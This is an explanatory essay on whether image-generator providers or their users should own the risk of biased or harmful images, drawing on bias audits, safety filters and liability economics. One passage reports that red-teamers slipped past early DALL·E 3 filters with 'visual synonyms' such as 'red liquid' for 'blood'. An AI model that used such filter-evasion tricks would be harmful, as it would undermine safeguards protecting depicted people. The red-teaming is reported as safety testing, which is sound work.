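# Who should own the risk of biased or harmful images: the providers of image generators or their users

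## What it means to own the risk of a generated image

A text-to-image generator turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. The provider is the organisation that offers the generator to the public, and is usually also the developer that trained its model. The user is the person who writes the prompt or uploads a photograph for the system to edit. Both shape the picture, and people disagree about which of them should be responsible when it stereotypes a group or harms someone.

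Two cases show how different those harms can be. In one, a user types "a CEO" and gets an image of a white man, as does nearly everyone else who types the same words. In the other, a user uploads a photograph of a stranger and has the system turn it into a sexual image.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

A developer trains a neural network on a very large number of captioned pictures until it associates words with visual features. For DALL·E 2, the generator that made this kind of tool widely known in 2022, OpenAI used hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. The network's association between "chief executive" and a certain appearance comes from the pictures that had similar words in their captions, not from a rule anyone wrote. OpenAI explained in a post on preparing DALL·E 2's training data that generative models are trained to match the distribution of that data, including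 its biases.

A developer's choices can also make an image generator more biased in ways users cannot see. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures before training, partly because a model trained on them might return explicit images for innocent prompts. But the filter made a stereotype worse. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on unfiltered data already drew more men than women, while the model trained on filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI guessed that the filter had removed more images of women than of men because pictures of women in the original data were more often sexualised, and because the filtering software might itself be biased. Consistent with this, filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI then gave the remaining images different weights in training, which brought both words back to within about 1%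 of their original frequency.

Many image generators are diffusion models. A High Court judgment on Getty Images' claim over the Stable Diffusion models, published by The National Archives, describes how such a model makes an image once it has been trained. The system starts from an image of random noise, and the network, guided by the prompt, removes the noise step by step until a picture emerges that fits the words. It does not use the training pictures at this stage, although training has shaped everything it does. Because the starting noise differs each time, the same prompt gives different pictures, which engineers call sampling. A prompt is under-specified if it leaves a visible trait open, as "a CEO" leaves gender and ethnicity open. What the system draws anyway is its default.

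The image generator that OpenAI (2025) built into GPT-4o is autoregressive rather than diffusion-based, meaning that it produces an image in sequence, with each part depending on the parts before it. The system's ability to alter uploaded images matters more than its method for the question of who should answer for a picture, because a user can upload a stranger's photograph and have it changed.

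The provider places a series of checks, called a safety stack, around the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a typical one. A language model compares the request with the company's policy before the image model receives anything. A second model then inspects the text and any uploaded picture, as well as the finished image before the user sees it. Some providers also change the prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed ones and removed the names of public figures, so the image model often received different words from those the user had typed.

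The cause of a biased or harmful image can be hard to trace because an image generator has many parts. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues) calls these products systems rather than models because text processing, filters and the image model all contribute to the result, and an outsider can seldom tell which of them produced it. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied two methods from safety engineering to a text-to-image product used by artists. It found possible failures in how data was prepared, in how models were joined and in how artists used the tool.

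### Who can see and change what

Besides the developer, provider and user, the chain often includes a business customer, which is a company that builds someone else's generator into its own product. The chain ends with people who had no part in making the image, namely the viewer and, if the image shows someone real, the depicted person.

| Party | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
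| Developer | The training data and the results of its own tests | The data, the training, and whether outsiders may download the model |
| Provider | The prompts, uploads and pictures of all its users | The rules, the checks, the rewriting of prompts, and who keeps an account |
| Business customer | What passes through its own product | Which generator it buys, and any instructions or checks it adds |
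| User | Their own prompts and pictures | The words, the upload, and whether to share the result |
| Depicted person | Usually nothing until the picture circulates | Almost nothing beforehand; afterwards they can complain or sue |
| Viewer | The picture, and perhaps a mark of its origin | Whether to believe it and whether to pass it on |

These positions change with how a generator reaches the public. Outside testers probed DALL·E 3 for OpenAI through both ChatGPT and the programming interface that businesses use, and the company noted that the two sometimes had different checks and could give different results. The same model may therefore be better guarded in one product than in another.

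The shift is greater with an open model, one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a legal analysis of child sexual abuse material, takes as its baseline a developer who releases a model but no app. That developer cannot store the requests or the images, and has no part in sharing them or earning money from them. The provider's row of the table therefore applies to the user or to no one.

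The depicted person has the least control in every version. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) reviews the literature and sorts the people involved by their power as well as their role. A small group of companies and well-funded institutions develops the generators, while the people the images affect may never have used one. OpenAI now attaches provenance data and an invisible watermark, which let software recognise a picture as machine-made. This helps a viewer who doubts a news photograph, but it does much less for a woman whose colleagues have already seen a sexual image of her, even if all of them know it is fake.

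### Harm the user asked for and harm nobody asked for

The edited photograph is a solicited harm: the user wanted the harmful image and said so. An unsolicited harm comes back in answer to a harmless request. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, gave one form of it a precise definition. Let $t$ be the prompt, $i$ the image that the model returns, and $H$ a score for how harmful either of them is. The model has amplified harm when

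$$H(i) > H(t) + \tau$$

that is, when the image scores worse than the prompt by more than a margin $\tau$. One of their examples is the prompt "black gay man", for which Stable Diffusion 2.1 returned a sexualised picture. OpenAI met the same problem in an early version of DALL·E 3, where a request for someone enjoying a picnic in a park could produce a suggestive image.

Hao and colleagues decline to set a value for $\tau$. They think it should depend on the product and that a wider range of people should have a say in it. So even with a mathematical definition of unsolicited harm, someone still has to decide how much of it to accept.

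The wording of a prompt also doesn't always reveal which kind of harm it has led to. OpenAI's testers got around the early DALL·E 3 checks with what the company calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for "blood". Because the words were innocent even though the intention was not, a score based on the text alone would attribute the harm to the model. The opposite also happens. Bird and colleagues take from earlier work the prompt "a hijabi having a drink", which might produce an image of a practising Muslim with a glass of alcohol. The user may have had tea in mind, and the offence came from the choice of drink, which the prompt didn't specify.

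### Harm in one picture and harm across thousands

The CEO example belongs with the unsolicited harms, but the harm lies in the pattern. A single picture of a white male chief executive is unobjectionable, since many chief executives are white men. Representational bias arises when a system stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group across many images. Hao and colleagues separate stereotyping from their own subject on similar grounds, because it concerns groups of people and need not involve anything unsafe in the picture itself.

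Measuring bias in an image generator takes a large sample. Luccioni and colleagues generated pictures for 146 professions with three systems. According to MIT Technology Review's account of their work, as relayed by href.leiden.digital's *See how biased AI image models are*, DALL·E 2 produced white men 97% of the time when given prompts like "CEO" or "director". *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) used 100 images for each job from each model it tested, and its margin of error was still about ten percentage points either way. A provider can run tests of this size whenever it likes, but a user who asks for four pictures and picks the best can't measure what the model produces by default.

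*GLEaN* (2026) makes the pattern visible to non-researchers by blending a thousand or more images from one prompt into a single composite face, which shows at a glance what the system usually produces for "a doctor" or "a felon". Pictures of groups can hide the problem. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 and found a much better balance of men and women in pictures of a software team than in pictures of one engineer. A team picture can include several sorts of people, so a default is easier to see when the prompt asks for only one person.

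Image generators no longer all depict a CEO as a white man by default. In the tests of *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Grok-2 and a Stable Diffusion model often drew white people for "CEO", whereas DALL·E 3 mostly drew Asian people and, for several jobs, more women than men. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) also found that a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 overrepresented Asian people among chief executives, relative to the US population. Skews have shifted more than they have disappeared. Across the four older Stable Diffusion generations that Gupta and Brown compared, the share of men over twenty jobs rose from 77% to 81%, then fell to 70% in the newest. The white male CEO is still a useful example if it is read as a default that some developer's choices produced and that could have been different.

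A single edited photograph is enough to injure an identifiable person, and it would be wrong even if it were the only one. Showing the harm therefore doesn't require a sample, though counting such images shows how large the problem is. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) cites one deepfake pornography site with up to 17 million hits a month, whose content almost exclusively targets women.

### Deciding, preventing and paying

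Owning a risk can mean deciding what is unacceptable, preventing it, or bearing the consequences when it happens. Arguments about whether providers or users should own the risk are often confused because one side is talking about who decides and the other about who bears the consequences.

For the prompt "a CEO", the hard part is deciding what the generator should show. Gupta and Brown use US labour statistics as their benchmark, in which 31% of chief executives are women. A generator that matched this figure would be accurate for one country in one year, and it would still show mostly men. Showing equal numbers of women and men would be fairer by another standard but less accurate. A user in Seoul or Lagos might reasonably want neither. OpenAI conceded that the more varied defaults it chose for DALL·E 3 might not match the make-up of "every, or even any, specific culture". Users, national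 publics and the groups depicted all have some claim to a say in the decision, and the provider's claim is not obviously the best.

A user can fix one picture by writing "a woman CEO", but only the developer or provider can prevent the same bias in the pictures that the next thousand people get from "a CEO". The harm is spread so thinly over the group the pictures leave out that hardly anyone in it could claim compensation. A company that fills a brochure with the results may be embarrassed, and the provider's reputation may suffer.

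Few people dispute that the image made from the stranger's photograph is unacceptable, but the person in the photograph, who has the strongest claim to decide, has not been asked. The user can prevent the image by not requesting it, and the provider can prevent it by refusing the request, unless the user is running an open model with no provider in between. Whatever the law provides, the depicted person is harmed first. Bird and colleagues describe damage to the victim's identity, bodily agency and self-image, and to her ability to take part in public life. A fine, a prison sentence or an award of damages can punish someone else or transfer money afterwards, but without these, she bears the consequences alone.

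So a rule can sensibly give the three jobs to different people. Users might choose the defaults they want while the provider does the engineering. A user might go to prison for an image that the provider also had a duty to block. Contracts can separate the jobs further. Under an indemnity, for example, a provider may promise to pay a business customer's losses from certain legal claims over images whose content the customer chose.

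### How the question arose in 2022

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a limited number of trusted users in April 2022 and took on most of these jobs itself. Content prohibited by its policy included sexual images, extreme violence and negative stereotypes. According to OpenAI's product page, its filters refused prompts and uploads that might break the policy, and it also used automated and human monitoring. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported on 18 May that the company had also asked early users not to share photorealistic images with faces while it worked on the system's biases. Human reviewers had confirmed a small number of violations, and those users lost their accounts.

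Reporting on that update, The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* asked whether responsibility lies with the tool's manufacturer or its users. The German technology site acknowledged that OpenAI had taken it on voluntarily, but objected that a company that writes and polices such rules has to define the limits of morality, art, free expression and good taste across cultures. In The Decoder's view, technology companies aren't good at this and it isn't their job.

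This objection has force against OpenAI's deciding, as the dispute over what a CEO should look like illustrates. It has much less force against OpenAI's preventing, because only OpenAI could run checks on a model that sat on its own servers. The objection also leaves out that OpenAI could not have stayed out of the matter by writing no rules, since its training data and filter had already determined what "a ceo" would look like before anyone used the service. In July 2022 OpenAI deliberately changed that default for prompts that gave no race or gender.

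When The Decoder raised its objection, DALL·E 2's users had made about 3 million images in total. By September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion a week with OpenAI's image models, according to company figures in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*. OpenAI still wrote the models' content policy.

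## Tests for deciding who should own the risk

In November 2022, six months after The Decoder's objection, computer scientists at PUCRS, a university in Brazil, made a similar one more systematically. Their preprint, *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (Parraga, More et al., 2022), surveyed 95 methods for making neural networks less biased. Near the end, they asked who should be responsible for dealing with unfairness and concluded that OpenAI "did not have to own this risk" in the case of DALL·E. The survey was later published in *ACM Computing Surveys* as *Fairness in Deep Learning* (2025), so the preprint may not reflect the group's final view.

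### Control over the output and exposure to it

Parraga and colleagues tie ownership of the risk to how much control a user has over a model's output and whether the output directly affects that user. Their examples are facial recognition and image generation.

Facial recognition systems make more mistakes with some demographic groups than with others, and police forces use them to look for suspects in surveillance footage. A person the software wrongly identifies has no control over the result and may be badly harmed by it, so Parraga and colleagues assign the risk to the technology's owner. With an image generator, they argue, users steer the output through their prompts, the pictures don't directly harm them, and the model can draw a varied set of people if asked. OpenAI took on the risk anyway, so one company made every decision about what counts as an unfair picture. Parraga and colleagues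 would have preferred that OpenAI let each user decide, and provide disclaimers about the model's biases and instructions for writing prompts that give more varied pictures.

Other parts of the survey support this view. Measures of fairness often conflict mathematically, so somebody has to choose among them. Developers can't anticipate every use of a model, so the person who knows what a picture is for may well choose better. Parraga and colleagues still hold developers responsible for telling people about a model's fairness risks. OpenAI already accepted that responsibility. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, said in a press article reposted by the AI Incident Database that a lot of the company's work on bias was "being transparent and upfront with users about the remaining limitations". The disagreement is over whether the company should have done more.

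The facial recognition example doesn't really fit the test, though. The test is about the user, and the user of a facial recognition system is often the police force or company that runs it. The people harmed are the ones it scans. Taken as worded, the test allows four kinds of case:

| | The output directly affects the user | The output mainly affects others |
|---|---|---|
| **The user has much control** | A woman generates pictures of women from her own country | A designer generates pictures of chief executives; a man edits a stranger's photograph |
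| **The user has little control** | A phone fails to recognise its owner's face | A police force searches footage for a suspect |

Parraga and colleagues assign the risk to the user in the top right cell and to the technology's owner in the bottom left. They offer no way to weigh the conflicting considerations in the other two cells. The police search falls in one of those two, and they reach a firm answer for it only because they switch from considering the user to considering the person scanned.

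Making the same switch for image generation changes the answer. The depicted person has no control over the prompt, and a sexual image of her affects her directly. She is in the same position as the person the police software misidentifies, so by the same reasoning the provider should own the risk. Parraga and colleagues mention that critics accused DALL·E of making deepfakes easier, but in reply they consider only the person who writes the prompt.

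Even so, her lack of control shows only that she shouldn't bear the risk herself. It isn't a reason to assign the risk to the provider rather than to the man who uploaded her photograph. Similarly, a misidentified suspect's helplessness isn't a reason to blame the software company more than the police officers who trusted a poor match.

People tend to take less care over harm that falls on someone else, and a user loses nothing by ignoring a disclaimer. So it is also odd to leave prevention to users on the ground that the pictures don't harm them. If anything, that is a reason to make users pay for the harm they cause, but Parraga and colleagues don't propose this.

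A later legal analysis, *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025), treats both the user's control and the developer's ability to foresee the use and its harms as central to liability. Like Parraga and colleagues, it says users of ordinary generative AI have clear authority over the result, because they can keep prompting and select what they like. But the provider may also be liable under the foreseeability test, since OpenAI could hardly have prohibited stereotypes and sexual images without foreseeing them. How much control prompts give users is an empirical question, and *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) found that even carefully written prompts didn't solve the problem of stereotypes.

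### Whether the pictures harm the people who ask for them

There is some evidence that generated pictures directly harm users. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, studied how people reacted to human faces made by Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts, such as "a front-facing photo of a person from Indonesia", varying the gender, country and continent.

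In the larger part of the study, 133 crowdworkers looked at the 50 images for "a person", chose 20 and arranged them by how well they matched their expectations. The researchers also measured how typical each image was of the model's output by calculating how closely it resembled the other 49. The workers' favourites were rarely typical. The image they placed most often in the top two rows ranked 40th of the 50 for typicality. Of the 74 workers who chose the third most typical image, 39 put it at the very bottom.

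That shows a mismatch but not yet harm, because the crowdworkers hadn't written the prompt and a picture of an unexpected person needn't hurt anyone. The evidence of harm comes from interviews with 14 people who already used Stable Diffusion. Each saw the pictures for two prompts that matched their gender or nationality. A woman from Bangladesh saw no women in the pictures of "a person from Bangladesh". The pictures of Bangladeshi women were better, but none of the 50 looked like anyone from her Indigenous community. A nonbinary interviewee described the people in the pictures of nonbinary people as "women-lite". For "a woman from Venezuela", the software had blacked out 8 of the 50 images as too explicit, and some of the women in the rest were undressed. The Venezuelan interviewee was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the task.

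A man from an Indian city objected less strongly. He thought it made sense for most of the pictures of Indians to show rural people, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had still hoped that one or two of the 50 would look like him.

Fourteen interviews can't show how common such reactions are, and Ghosh and colleagues don't claim they can. The researchers also chose the prompts and asked interviewees whether they saw themselves represented, which may have led the interviewees to look for faults. But Parraga and colleagues made a general claim about users, so even a few counterexamples matter. The Venezuelan case counts especially against that claim because the prompt already specified gender and nationality. A disclaimer advising users to say whom they want to see would not have helped, and few people would think to add "fully dressed" when requesting a front-facing photo.

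So some users belong in the top left cell of the table, where they have control and the output affects them too. Anger at a stereotype is an injury, though a much smaller one than a woman suffers when her colleagues see a fake sexual image of her. It falls mostly on users whose own group the model stereotypes.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study law ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The idea owes much to Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar who wrote about accidents in the 1960s. Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*, explain that Calabresi thought the law should give both injurers and victims an incentive to behave in the way that is best for society, rather than try to eliminate accidents altogether. Some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. Calabresi and Melamed (1972),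 in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, therefore seek to minimize the combined costs of accidents and of avoiding them. As a rule, this means putting the costs of accidents on whoever "can most cheaply avoid them". Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider, and LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) includes the idea among the factors that shape how governments intervene in AI.

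An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. Suppose that one image in 1,000 does harm worth 100, so the average harm is 0.10 per image. The provider can run a filter that costs 0.01 per image and prevents 80% of the harm. The user can instead check each picture before sharing it, which takes time worth 0.05 and prevents 60%. If the two precautions work independently, the costs per image are:

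| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| User's check | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Provider's filter | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.068 |

Using the filter alone gives the lowest total cost, because adding the user's check would cost 0.05 and prevent only another 0.012 of harm. A law that made the provider pay for harm would give it good reason to install the filter, since it would spend 0.01 to save 0.08. If the law made users pay instead and the provider ran no filter, users would check every picture, and the total cost would be three times as high as with the filter alone.

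In theory, users who had to pay could solve this by choosing a better service. A filter would cut their costs from 0.09 per image to 0.02, so they should be willing to pay up to 0.07 for it, and it costs the provider 0.01. Calabresi and Melamed discuss this kind of bargain, which leads to an efficient result if everyone has perfect knowledge and negotiating costs nothing. Neither condition holds for image generators. Users seldom know how often a generator goes wrong, and a depicted person can't negotiate before she knows the picture exists.

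The answer also depends on the numbers. If a harmful image did damage worth more than about 417 instead of 100, the user's check would be worth adding to the filter. A newspaper about to print a picture may be in that position. The example leaves out the harmless requests that a filter refuses by mistake. If those refusals cost users more than 0.06 per image, the user's check alone would be the better choice.

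Research on AI in general leans towards holding the developer responsible. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to identify developers as the least-cost avoiders, particularly when they know much more about the system than the people operating it. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues the opposite for securities law, because a financial firm that uses a general-purpose model has a compliance team and so is better placed than the developer to prevent a breach. Both arguments depend on who has the relevant knowledge. A provider knows what its model usually draws for "a nurse", while an advertising agency knows who will see the picture and what text will appear beside it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) accordingly considers separate fairness duties for providers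 and for the companies that build a provider's model into their own products.

If it isn't clear who the least-cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can most easily get that party to act. For a hosted image generator, this is usually the provider, which can warn users, charge them more or close their accounts, whereas a single user can't persuade it to retrain a model. There is still a case for leaving users with some liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss under the rules will tend to do too little to prevent it.

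### Users who are never caught or can't pay

Liability may not stop someone who wants to make a sexual image of a stranger, even though the economic test seems to give him the whole risk. He is by far the least-cost avoider, because he only has to refrain. But suppose, with invented numbers, that courts hold one such user in 50 liable for the full harm of 100. His expected cost is then 2, and if the picture is worth more than that to him, he has a financial reason to go ahead.

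A court could try to correct for this by ordering the one user who is caught to pay 5,000, but he may not have the money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court, from the "judgment proof" one, who doesn't pay the appropriate damages. Malicious users of image generators can be both.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens when injurers can't pay in full. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as if it were $30,000, since that is all he can lose. Let $x$ be the cost of the care someone takes, $p(x)$ the probability of an accident at that level of care, and $L$ the loss if it happens. Society is best off when the injurer minimises

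$$x + p(x)L$$

But if the injurer's assets $y$ are smaller than $L$, and he cares only about his average costs, he will minimise

$$x + p(x)y$$

under a rule that makes him pay for any harm he causes. The less he owns, the less care he takes, and below a certain level of wealth he takes none. The problem is smaller under a negligence rule because someone who takes proper care then owes nothing, which makes care more worthwhile.

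Shavell's model assumes that injurers always face liability. If only a fraction $q$ of them are caught, the expected penalty is $q$ times the damages or the injurer's assets, whichever is smaller. A malicious user who has assets of 1,000 and a one in 50 chance of being caught can't face an expected payment above 20, however large the court's award.

Shavell considers several remedies. Compulsory insurance helps if insurers can see how careful their customers are, but can make people less careful if they can't. An insurer would have trouble monitoring what someone types into an image generator. Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but it is costly to society and the user still has to be caught. Governments can also regulate safety directly, or extend liability to someone who has assets and can control the injurer, as the law does when it holds employers liable for their employees.

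A provider controls whether its users get their pictures, though it isn't their employer. In the invented example, a filter that stopped 80% of malicious requests would prevent harm worth an average of 80 per malicious request. It would be worth having if only one request in 8,000 were malicious. Determined users will try to get around the filter, as OpenAI's testers did, but even if it stopped only 10% of malicious requests, it would still be worth having if one request in 1,000 were malicious.

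Large providers can also usually pay damages, which most users can't. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes joint and several liability for negligent deployers and users of generative AI, so the victim could collect the whole award from any of them. A woman who couldn't get money from the man who made the image could then get it from a provider whose carelessness had helped him. The paper's experiment with mock jurors suggests that jurors would be unlikely to find an innocent company negligent just to get the victim paid. The paper also acknowledges that the rule might burden small and medium-sized companies and slow innovation.

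This reasoning fails when the provider is a tiny company with no assets, or when the user runs an open model and no provider is involved. Other organisations may still be able to help. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which uses image-based sexual abuse as its example, argues that taking part in managing AI risks shouldn't depend on owning or controlling the model.

Calabresi and Melamed didn't regard efficiency as the only consideration, and their distinction between two ways of protecting a right shows what efficiency alone leaves out. Under a liability rule, someone may override another person's right by paying a price that a court sets. Under a property rule, they need the other person's consent. If only a liability rule protected people from fake sexual images, a rich person could make one of anybody and treat the damages as a fee. Most people would say the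 depicted person is entitled to refuse, whatever the price.

### Intention, foresight and benefit

Blame depends heavily on intention, as well as on who could easily have prevented the harm. A man who uploads a stranger's photograph to make a sexual image is therefore more blameworthy than the company whose filter failed to block it. The company may still be to blame for a poor filter, but its fault doesn't reduce his, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

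A user who types "a CEO" intends no harm and often doesn't foresee any. According to *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (2023), expert users tended to know about gender and racial bias in these models, while novices often didn't. When people notice a biased picture, they often take it for a one-off mistake. The disclaimers that Parraga and colleagues recommend could help users who read them foresee the harm, but users who know a model is biased may still be unable to avoid the bias.

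*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) makes this point about copyright, arguing that holding users liable for every infringing output would be neither just nor effective, because punishment can't make people avoid copying they can't control. Under its approach, users are culpable if they misbehave and providers are culpable if their training data falls short of a set standard, so in a given case both might be culpable, or neither. The same reasoning applies to the suggestive picture that came back when someone asked for a picnic in a park, since fining that user would not have made the generator less likely to produce another one.

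Providers rarely intend either kind of harm, but they foresee both. A company whose users make billions of pictures a week can be nearly certain that some users are trying to abuse the system, even if it can't tell which. It also earns money from subscriptions and fees, and many people think that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the injuries it causes. This argument also applies to users, who get the pictures they wanted, but not to the person depicted, who gets nothing.

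Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023) that people who use generative AI earn less credit for good outputs than blame for bad ones. We praise an artist for skill and effort, and a ten-word prompt may show little of either. Blame requires only malice or carelessness, which even a prompt that short can show. Users therefore can't escape responsibility for a harmful picture on the grounds that nobody would call them its artist. A company that advertises its generator's best pictures as evidence of what its technology can do is also in a weak position to claim that the worst ones are entirely its users' work.

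People also blame the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, about a third of the mock jurors did so in at least one scenario, and some of that blame ended up with the victim or the user. Because software can't pay damages, blaming it may leave the victim with less compensation.

### The case for leaving the risk with users

The best case for user ownership rests partly on freedom of expression, and it doesn't require users to have complete control. A provider that must pay for every harmful picture, but earns only a few cents from a harmless one, has good reason to refuse any doubtful request, which might include political satire, nude figure studies and pictures of war. If users bore the risk instead, they could decide for themselves whether a picture was worth it.

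Users have an interest in receiving pictures as well as making them. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that required the postal service to hold back "communist political propaganda" from people who had requested it. Justice Brennan wrote that the right to receive information is fundamental. If the same protection covers what AI systems produce, some laws that would hold their makers liable may be unconstitutional. This would limit what governments can demand, but it wouldn't oblige a private company to produce whatever its customers ask for. The case also concerned political material, so it gives little support for a right to receive a fake nude of a neighbour.

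Often only the user knows the context of an image. A picture of a bruised woman might be for a domestic violence charity or for a threatening message. An all-male boardroom would be a stereotype in a careers brochure but accurate in a history of banking in the 1950s. The provider sees the same prompt either way. This is a strong argument for letting users decide how the people in their pictures should look, but a much weaker one when the user has a stranger's photograph. He knows that she hasn't consented but has every reason to hide it, and his knowledge only helps to prevent harm if he wants to prevent it.

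Defenders of user ownership can also appeal to how we treat ordinary tools. When someone draws a racist cartoon or fakes a photograph by hand with editing software, we hold that person responsible, not the maker of the pen or the software. a16z, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in the outcome, makes a related argument about AI in general. It argues that existing law already reaches people who use AI to commit crimes such as fraud, and that regulating development would burden startups more than their richer competitors. It is right that existing law reaches these users, but punishing them is compatible with giving providers duties too.

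Faking a convincing photograph with a pen takes skill and time, which limits how many people do it, while an image generator needs only a sentence. The pen's manufacturer never sees what its customers draw, but the provider of an online generator receives every request and delivers every picture. *Unsettled Law* (2024) similarly compares generative models with books. American courts have resisted treating the information in a book as a product that can be defective. But a book's author writes for a broad audience, whereas a generative model responds to one person, who usually can't find out why it gave a particular answer or change how it works. *Unsettled Law* leaves open whether this should change who is liable. Getty Images' case against Stability AI showed that there can even be a dispute over who counts as having produced the picture.

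The comparison with ordinary tools is most convincing for an open model running on someone's own computer. Its developer can't see or refuse requests, much like the maker of a photo editor. If the user asks for a racist cartoon, it is natural to blame the user, as we would if they had drawn it. But an open model, unlike a pen, has defaults that fill in whatever the user doesn't specify. Someone drawing a chief executive with a pen has to choose what the person looks like, even if they draw another white man.

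## How much of an image the prompt decides

Parraga and colleagues would leave the risk of biased images with users because users steer the output through their prompts. But a prompt such as "a photo of a CEO" specifies only the person's job. The model's defaults supply the age, looks, clothes and surroundings, and those defaults depend largely on the developer's data and training, which make some features appear more often than others.

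Users usually see too few pictures to notice what a model tends to draw and correct for it. If they could, they might still be in control.

### What four pictures can show

Suppose that 95% of a model's "CEO" images show men and that each picture is an independent draw. The chance that a batch of four shows only men is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

or about 81%. With a model that drew equal numbers of women and men, the chance would be $0.5^4$, or about 6%. With one that matched the US workforce, in which 69% of chief executives are men, it would be about 23%.

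So a user who gets four men can't tell whether the model is heavily skewed or simply matches the workforce. Users can also miss a real bias, because about 19% of those who asked the 95% model for four pictures would get at least one woman and could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. Twenty pictures would distinguish the two models much better, though someone who needs one picture of a chief executive has little reason to ask for that many. The 95% model would draw twenty men in a row 36% of the time, and the model that matched the workforce would do so less than 0.1% of the time.

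### What bias audits have found

Researchers get around this problem with bias audits, in which they generate hundreds or thousands of pictures from a fixed set of prompts and count who appears in them. Two of the best-known audits appeared at conferences in 2023. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, by Bianchi and colleagues, used ten prompts with 100 images each, according to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. Gupta and Brown's summary says that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew workers who matched historical stereotypes more closely than they matched the current workforce. Not all the prompts were about jobs, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. The other audit, by Luccioni and colleagues, covered many more jobs but made only 30 pictures for each prompt.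 It found that men and white people dominated.

Newer models have different defaults, but these can be just as lopsided. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested the versions of GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image that were available in January 2026. Each model made 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, and software then classified the apparent gender and race of every face. It labelled about 96% of Gemini's people and 97% of GPT's as white. The share of men varied much more:

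| Prompt | Men drawn by GPT Image 1.5 | Men drawn by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The wording of a prompt clearly affects the images GPT Image 1.5 produces. But hardly anyone would guess that "a human being" produces a man and "someone" usually produces a woman, so a user who picks one of these phrases influences the result without controlling it. A user who switched from one company's product to the other's could also get the opposite default with the same prompt.

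Words that seem to have nothing to do with gender can also influence whether an image shows a man or a woman. One prompt in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a person sipping hot chocolate and reading in a quaint European café. The model it tested associated reading with women, as it did the words "pink" and "child", but the café made no difference. Sometimes the system adds the decisive word itself. In an example from *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), a system automatically expanded a neutral prompt about a cab driver, calling the driver "he" and dressing him in a worn leather jacket and khaki trousers.

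The older, open Stable Diffusion models that Gupta and Brown tested drew mostly men, even for jobs held mostly by women. Of their 8,000 images, which covered twenty jobs and five ways of phrasing the request, 76% showed men. For the ten jobs that women have historically dominated, the figure was 58%. Women hold 82% of social work jobs in the United States, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew women in only 22% of its pictures of social workers. Gupta and Brown also think newer versions are more sensitive to phrasing, since the typical variation between phrasings rose from 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence because they made only 20 pictures per phrasing for each job, and with samples that small, chance alone can produce differences of about ten points.

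*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* found strong defaults in more recent models from OpenAI and Google. It took 25 prompts from real university course materials and made ten images of each with GPT Image 2 and ten with Imagen 4. GPT Image 2 drew 64 people programming alone, and all of them were men. When the prompts described people programming together, it drew 114 men and 105 women. For single people using AI, GPT Image 2 drew ten men and Imagen 4 drew ten women. Ten pictures are a small sample, but a model that drew men and women equally often would be very unlikely to produce such a one-sided result. Whether a lecturer's slide shows a woman may therefore depend on how many people are in the scene or which company's product the university bought.

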